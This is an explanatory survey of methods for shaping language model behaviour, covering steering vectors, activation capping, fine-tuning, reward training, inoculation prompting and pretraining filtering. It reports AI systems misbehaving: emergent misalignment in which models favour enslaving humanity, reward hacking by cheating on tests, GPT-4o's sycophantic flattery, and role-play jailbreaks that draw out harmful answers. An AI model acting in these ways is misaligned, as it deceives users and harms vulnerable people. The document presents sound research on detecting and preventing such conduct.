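Steering vectors often work on average but fail on particular inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and for others the vector had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Vectors also worked less well when the prompt differed from those used to build them.

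To find out why, Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired training texts. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, since the average of widely varying differences may describe none of them well. It was also more reliable when texts with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction in the model, so no choice of strength will make a single vector reliable. A developer can check both properties before steering the model.

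Fan and colleagues measured failure on a much larger scale. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, varied the strength, and had another model label 1.4 million outputs. An output could miss the concept (*under-steering*), express it in a coherent answer, or become incoherent (*over-steering*). For example, a model steered towards using emojis and asked what machine learning is could give a normal answer without emojis, a normal answer with a few, or an answer that degenerates into a row of emojis.

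Only 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a developer who tuned the strength would do better. But the right strength differed between concepts, and for some concepts the outputs went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer. With the difference-of-means method on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 12% for these features and 27% for broad traits such as a persona. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly found that one direction was not enough to reproduce several formatting instructions.

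Fan's team then tried to predict which of the three outcomes would occur from the first few tokens of the answer. They trained a classifier on comparisons of the activations with and without steering at several layers. For concepts it had not seen in training, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each outcome equal weight and has a maximum of 1. This is accurate enough for a developer to abandon bad settings early, which greatly reduces the computation needed to find a suitable strength, but the developer still needs to check the final text.

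### What else a steering vector changes

A steering vector that changes the intended behaviour can also change others unintentionally. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026). They steered each behaviour they could at five strengths and had a judge model score the outputs for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

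Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a side effect, an average of 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. The number of side effects varied widely between behaviours. In the smallest model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

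About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects. Many side effects were also asymmetric. Steering a model to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in each direction, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

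This undermines the common safety check of measuring the angle between two steering vectors and assuming they won't interfere if the angle is wide. The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A, so it can't predict two opposite effects. The best measure of this kind explained 23% of the variation in side effects. A wide angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

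Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change in one layer would carry through to later layers, using only ordinary text from the unsteered model. For the side effects they flagged as important, they correctly predicted in 68% to 78% of cases whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. These predictions would help a developer decide what to test first.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit in advance on how many percentage points steering could take off a model's scores on three standard tests. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the strongest steering within that limit, then froze the setting and checked it on new questions. With a limit of one point, 37.5% of the settings still steered the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

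The one-point result may look worse than it is. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and with at most 1,500 questions per test, sampling error alone could account for much of the one point allowed. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests, and the effects on multiple-choice questions did not carry over consistently to free text.

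### The Assistant Axis

Some developers want to preserve a model's trained character rather than give it a new trait. A model can leave that character when a prompt assigns it another role or when a conversation gradually draws it away. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

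The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from analyst and teacher to ghost and demon. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the rest, then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards, to roles such as analysts, reviewers and consultants. The model's normal assistant character was close to the analyst end.

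The *Assistant Axis* is a standard steering vector: the model's average activations as the normal assistant minus its average activations when playing other roles. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it take on roles more completely. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

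Lu and colleagues also added the axis to two base models, which had no assistant training. When steered towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from kinds of people described in the pretraining data, which fits the Bayesian account.

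#### What pulls a model away

Lu and colleagues had other models play users with a backstory and a topic, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody had tried to manipulate them.

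The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model in its normal character. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away from that character. In one test, Qwen accepted the role of a broker of insider information and answered several unethical requests. A run of ordinary questions that called for explanations then partly undid the role. Qwen's activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

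Coding may be less safe in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift with coding agents across 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset them, but a single "anchor" largely restored the intended manner. Lu's coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, so the two results are compatible.

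Distance from the assistant end is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model will do harm. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then a harmful request, the correlation between its position and the rate of harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

#### A cap on the activations

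Lu and colleagues then prevented the model from moving too far. Their method, *activation capping*, replaces h with

h − min(h·u − τ, 0)u

where u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ is a minimum value. If the component along the axis is below τ, this is affine editing with b equal to τ. If it is above τ, nothing changes. With τ at 1, a component of −1 rises to 1 and a component of 3 stays at 3. An ordinary steering vector would have pushed both.

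They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values from their role-play data, which was close to the assistant's own average. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a harmful role to get a harmful answer. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

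This is a better trade-off than most steering achieves, but many harmful answers remain. Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers also chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the reduction look larger than it is.

Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening the model and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With it, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not reinforce the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact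 with other people. These are single cases with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were ideal. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none was reasoning step by step.

The cap also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate extractions in English scored 0.97. The Spanish direction scored 0.91 against the English one, and the Swahili direction scored 0.38.

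In English, the model's normal state was above the English cap, so the cap would not change it. In all 30 other languages it was below the cap, and generally furthest below in languages that are rare on the web. A cap meant only for unusual behaviour would therefore alter ordinary answers in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but did not apply the cap, so how much those answers would change is unknown. In their steering tests, using a language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful answers by only about two percentage points. Still, a developer who tested the cap only in English would miss the problem.

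### Activation steering compared with prompts

All this work would be easier to justify if activation steering gave better results than prompts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts, using the two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to unrelated requests. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

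3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing. Prompting beat every activation method in the original comparison. Some newer methods have since beaten it on this score.

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a wider set of tests called SteerScope. They used it on the same two models to compare 19 activation methods with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. They measured side effects by averaging eleven scores, which also covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests.

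On both models, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more side effects. The table gives some results for the 9-billion-weight model on English requests. Each column shows a change on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
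| One fixed instruction with the concept inserted | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's substitute for a prompt, applied at every layer. HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a vector from a description. The plain difference of means did worst, adding less than half as much of the concept as the tailored prompt and reducing relevance far more.

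A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt did, with a drawback that some users might accept. It also expressed them nearly as strongly as the fixed instruction did, with much less loss of relevance. The fixed instruction told the model to bring in the concept even if it made no sense, and the model evidently did so. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered as much as the choice between prompting and steering.

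Yang and colleagues checked whether their result depended on giving the eleven side effects equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method was better than the tailored prompt on both effect and side effects. When nearly all the weight fell on a few side effects, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one kind of damage may therefore find a better method than a prompt. Both models are small and date from 2024, and prompting would presumably work even better on a model that follows instructions better.

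In the hiring experiment, by contrast, editing activations kept racial and gender gaps small after anti-bias instructions had failed. The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. SteerScope rewards a method for adding a concept to the text, which an instruction-following model can readily do when asked. An employer who wants fair decisions needs the model to stop using information it has already worked out from the résumé. An instruction to ignore race leaves that information in the activations, where it can still affect the decision, while affine editing removes it. A hiring decision is also a single yes or no, so an edit has little chance to make the text less fluent.

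The careers service would need both kinds of control if it ran an open model. Removing the component for gender might make the model describe nurses and pilots with the same mixture of "he" and "she", but the service wants "they", and the easiest way to get that is still to ask for it in the prompt.

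## Fine-tuning and reward training

Fine-tuning and reward training change p, the model's probabilities, whereas a prompt changes x, the text the model starts from. After the right training, the model could call the nurse "they" when asked simply for a job description. The careers service would no longer have to request this wording, but it also couldn't undo the change by deleting a line from the prompt.

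### Moving a prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* is the form of training closest to prompting. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a model to behave without a prompt C as it had behaved with it. They ran the original model with C in front of ordinary text, then trained it to give the same probabilities when C was missing. The training minimises

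D( p(y | C, x) ‖ p_new(y | x) )

Here D is the *KL divergence*, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)], which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q assigns less probability to answers that p makes likely. If a model writes "they" 95% of the time with an instruction and 30% of the time without it (invented numbers), the divergence is 0.96. If training raises the 30% to 90%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

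Askell's team distilled a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Fine-tuning directly on those conversations would have had a different effect, which the paper illustrates with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't start its next answer with 64, because it has only learned that such lists are common.

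On 1,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, distillation reduced toxicity about as much as prompting did. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the models slightly worse. In return, distillation frees the context space that the prompt C took up.

A distilled model imitates a prompted one, including its failures. If a prompt produces a good description of a nurse 41% of the time, a perfect copy of the prompted model will too. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) adds a filtering step that can improve on the prompt. A model reasons and answers with safety rules in its prompt, a judge model selects the good answers, and the developers fine-tune on those with the rules removed from the prompt.

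### Eighty written answers

A developer can also have a person write the answers. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, changed GPT-3's behaviour by fine-tuning it on only 80 questions and answers. They chose sensitive topics, wrote a position on each, drafted questions, and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered general subjects such as history and housing policy, and the other ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" They then tested the fine-tuned model and revised the set once to fix the model's weaknesses.

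The final test had 40 questions, 34 of which resembled nothing in the training set. Raters who didn't know which model had written each answer found that the fine-tuned models' answers were closer to the positions. Those answers were also less toxic, and the largest models improved most. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models were less toxic than the originals but more toxic than the other fine-tuned models, so training on good prose explains only part of the reduction. On most tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

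Eighty answers are too few to teach a model what to write about dozens of new topics. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its pretraining data. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning raised the prior of a kind of document the model could already write. They warn that the method may therefore work less well for cultures with little text in the pretraining data.

Some biases changed instead of disappearing. The words that the original models linked most strongly with women were about motherhood and anatomy, and included a slur. After fine-tuning, the words included "independent" but also "tomboy". For Jewish people, a stereotype about intelligence replaced derogatory words.

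*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement in this process but notes that it requires labour, time and money, and that the result depends on the values of the engineers, the writers and the people who rate the outputs. Writing 80 example descriptions that include nurses and midwives would be manageable for the careers service, provided the company that owns the model allows fine-tuning.

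### Rewards from human comparisons

Sample answers show a model what a good reply looks like, but not which of its own replies are better than others. Reward training adds this information. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine outputs. A reward model then learned to give every answer a score r, such that

probability that a contractor prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

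A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. The team then used reinforcement learning, on another 31,000 prompts, to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

where p_old is the model after fine-tuning on sample answers. The second term is a penalty for moving away from p_old, and its average is again a KL divergence. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

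Some algebra gives the distribution that would score best:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose that 1% of a model's descriptions call the nurse "they", and that these score two points more than the rest. With β at 0.5, their odds are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and their share rises from 1% to 36%. With β at 0.25, their share would be 97%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a rare answer can become the default even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

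Contractors preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Reward training also lowered scores on some standard tests, but mixing in ordinary pretraining text reduced the drop.

InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and its bias scores were no better. The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group or gender mentioned, and a model counted as unbiased if it gave both sentences the same probability. Asking for respectful text made InstructGPT's bias score worse, apparently because the model then favored one sentence in each pair more strongly, whether or not it was the stereotyped one.

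The contractors' instructions may explain the result for toxicity. They were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness when producing the training data, so the reward did little to encourage respectful output unless a user asked for it. Developers later rewarded safety directly. Meta reported in 2023 that about 25% of the outputs of its largest Llama 2 base model were toxic on the ToxiGen test, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, OpenAI reported 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4.

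Bias has been harder to remove. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) adapted psychology tests for eight assistants and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in models that look fair on standard tests. The hiring experiments also suggest that bias persists after training. This is likely because a reward scores answers to one prompt at a time, so it rarely penalises unequal treatment.

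### Training on written principles

Human comparisons are expensive, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them to work out what overall standard they imply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles.

Bai's team started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The helpful-only model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. The team fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. The model from this *supervised stage* was less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness.

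The reward stage closed the gap. For each pair of answers, a model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. Bai's team combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before. They skipped context distillation, which they had used in earlier work, because reward training improved the model much more.

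Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human comparisons. The new model also explained its objections instead of giving a stock refusal. But the test favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the older human comparisons had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that written principles can replace many labels, but it is weaker evidence that they do better than labels collected under the same instructions.

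The wording of the principles also gave less precise control than the word "constitution" suggests. Bai's team found that using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but didn't raise harmlessness scores. Many of the model's criticisms were inaccurate, and large models improved their answers almost as much without writing criticisms.

Anthropic later used a variant of the method to train character. According to its post *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude writes questions about a trait, answers them in keeping with that trait, and ranks the answers, and Anthropic then trains on the rankings. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude that describes how Claude should behave and explains why. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages, including to generate training conversations.

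The independent study *Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) trained eleven different characters into three open models. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters set by a system prompt or activation steering, and the models lost little general ability. This is the main argument for training in a character when a company wants its assistant to have a consistent manner.

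### When training teaches too much

A model trained on a reward learns whatever raises it, including behavior nobody intended. OpenAI's goblins are one example. In another, Bai's team trained a model for too long, and it began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to replies where they didn't belong. Anyone reading the outputs would notice these habits, but other changes are harder to find because they appear on topics far from those used in training.

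In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of enslaving humanity. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model must have learned from the deception as well as the code.

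Researchers have since found the same effect in many settings:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it in GPT-4o with wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.
- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites similar results with bad medical, financial and sports advice in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It notes that an affected model may still refuse harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the problem.
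- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, one of them with 397 billion weights.

Narrow training harms a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before this training partly predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

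The Bayesian account offers an explanation similar to the one for the rival type of document. Secretly flawed code fits an assistant that is careless only about security, but it also fits one that wishes its users harm. The training examples raise the probability of both, and which gains more depends on the priors. By the same logic, a careers service that fine-tuned a model on recruitment pages written to hide night shifts and low pay might make it less honest about other things. This is speculative but worth testing before release.

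### Inoculation prompting

If the problem comes from what the training data seems to reveal about the assistant, a prompt can give a different explanation for the data. Two groups proposed this in October 2025 under the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt to every training example instructing the model to show the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when people use the model.

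The simplest test trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to write in capitals, somewhat less reliably, but kept answering in English.

The likely reason is that training pushes hardest on text to which the model assigns low probability. When there are two possible answers and the model gives the one in the training data probability p, the push on that answer's log odds is 1 − p. In an invented example where the training answer is in Spanish and a prompt raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Inoculation uses a prompt during training to keep an effect out of the weights, while context distillation trains the model to reproduce a prompt's effect without the prompt.

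Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The content of the prompt mattered, since one of similar length and wording that didn't mention flawed code had no such benefit.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other kinds of bad data in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, every sample program cheated by passing the visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. In another, they trained a model on toxic but persuasive Reddit replies, and four of five prompts reduced the harassment it learned.

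They also suggest choosing the prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. This measure correlated with the later benefit at 0.57 in two settings, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in a fourth. But the method failed on a base model that ignored the instructions. Small changes in wording also mattered, so training this way is unpredictable in the same way as prompting. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

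In November 2025 Anthropic reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and said it had begun using the technique to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models scored much like models that had never learned to cheat. It also tested whether a model would get the same benefit from first being trained on documents claiming that such cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but became misaligned anyway.

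The weakness is that the right prompt may still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" brought broad misalignment back in their inoculated models, although that prompt had not appeared in training and asked for nothing beyond bad code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem in this way. In its tests of GPT-4o, prompts that resembled coding work raised the rate of misaligned answers. Ordinary questions alone can't show that a remedy has worked, so a developer should also test with prompts that look like the training data.

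### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) works on activations instead of text. Chen's team automated the usual method for making a steering vector, so a developer only has to describe a trait, such as sycophancy. System prompts that call for the trait or its opposite produce the contrasting answers used to compute the vector.

They used the vectors mainly to watch and control training. When they fine-tuned two small models on flawed data, the shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model later showed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They also added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, which they call *preventative steering*. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector supplies the trait from outside, so training pushes the weights less towards it. This harmed general knowledge less than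 subtracting the vector while the finished model was running.

The recipe depends on the model acting out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that "evil" was an ordinary persona direction in one model but behaved like a safety rule in another, where the standard recipe couldn't recover it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for various roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. A vector can therefore reduce a trait without describing it well.

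Persona vectors may also help developers measure rare faults. Three hundred ordinary tests would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to make sycophancy and invented facts more common, as one step in estimating how often they occur without steering.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

An update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the company had to choose between correcting this with a prompt and changing the model. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising poor ideas, and OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

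OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* attributes the change partly to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Several changes that had each looked helpful also seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a user trial had good results. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

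OpenAI changed the system prompt first, late on Sunday 27 April. The programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of the old and new versions. OpenAI had previously instructed ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, which was similar to Grok's instructions three months later. The new version instead included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

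OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm quickly. But the weights still encoded the behavior learned from the reward, and the company evidently didn't trust a few sentences to suppress it. Restoring the old model removed that behavior completely, along with any improvements in the update. Neither step produced a better model. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. According to the GPT-5 system card, system prompts are easy to change but affect outputs less than post-training does.

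That is a fair summary of this case, but OpenAI never published a comparison of the updated GPT-4o under the old and new prompts, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the flattery the new prompt removed.

### Political even-handedness and who defines it

Developers use training and system prompts together for political subjects. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes how Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as answering without revealing conservative or liberal sympathies. Anthropic also adds instructions on even-handedness to the system prompt, which it can revise between training runs.

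To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in political side, such as a request to defend a Democratic policy and one to defend its Republican counterpart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped equally well with both requests in each pair.

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% |
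| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% |

Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect these scores. The table therefore can't show how much of each result comes from training, and GPT-5 might have scored higher with its ChatGPT system prompt.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to highly charged in either direction. A model scored the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and dismissing the user's view. GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions drew the least neutral answers. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of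 political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so one can infer little from this figure about bias in political conversations.

Each company wrote its own definition, chose the questions and used its own model as the judge. The definitions are reasonable, but others were possible. Equal treatment of two American parties is a poor standard for a user in India, and giving both sides equal depth can mislead when the evidence favours one.

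All of post-training has the same problem, and Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about it. Their model reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It also reflected those of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and the early customers whose prompts they used. Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on American law and international human rights law, and said no single body should decide what counts as appropriate everywhere.

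In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine social categories of the BBQ bias benchmark, and was about as capable. But the researchers still had to choose the participants, remove duplicate statements and turn the rest into training data.

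An American executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can disclose any ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt, the model's specification and test results, without handing over the weights. An agency can learn from these documents what the supplier intended, but it would need its own tests to find out what the model actually learned in training.

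## Changing the pretraining data

Prompts, run-time controls and post-training all act on a model that has already been pretrained. The company that trains the model can also change the pretraining data by removing, labelling, rewriting or adding documents. In the Bayesian account, this changes p(t), the prior probability of each type of document.

### Removing documents

The usual way to remove toxic text is to score every document with a classifier and drop those above a chosen threshold. Dropping every document that contains a word on a list of obscenities takes less compute. As an example of current practice, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and "not safe for work" content, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

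In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights to test the effects of choices about pretraining data. They scored C4, a large public collection of web pages, for toxicity with the Perspective API and filtered it at five thresholds, which kept between 61% and 98% of the text. Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. It would therefore make a model less able to moderate a forum, for example.

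Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Having less training text may explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8% of the text, scores on these questions rose by 1.7%, and the model recognised toxicity better than all the others.

Text that a classifier labels toxic can be high quality in other ways. In the Pile, books ranked among the best sources for quality but also contained the most toxic language. Leaving them out removed about 7% of the text and made models 6.2% less likely to write toxic text, but 1.3% worse at recognising it. Leaving out Wikipedia made models 4.2% more likely to write toxic text. A filter that kept only text resembling books and Wikipedia improved most scores but also made models more toxic, so developers can't assume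 that a quality filter will reduce toxicity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions the need for quality filters because it found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to poor text.

Filters also remove some people's language more than others'. In 2021 Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that the word list originally used to filter C4 removed documents in African American English far more often than documents in white-aligned English. It also tended to remove text that mentioned gay and lesbian people. Classifiers can have the same fault. Longpre and colleagues warn that the Perspective API marks some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data. Filtering pretraining data in this way can leave the model with little knowledge of how a group of people writes, which is a greater loss than the harmless answers an output filter blocks by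 mistake.

### Labelling documents and asking for the label

A developer can keep the unwanted text but mark it. Salesforce trained CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion weights, on texts that each began with a *control code* for their source or subject. A user who began a prompt with the code for reviews got text written like a review.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied this idea to quality of conduct. In their *conditional training*, a reward model scores the pretraining text, and the language model learns to predict each piece of text given its score. In the simplest version there are two marks, one for good text and one for bad, so the model learns both

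p(text | good) and p(text | bad)

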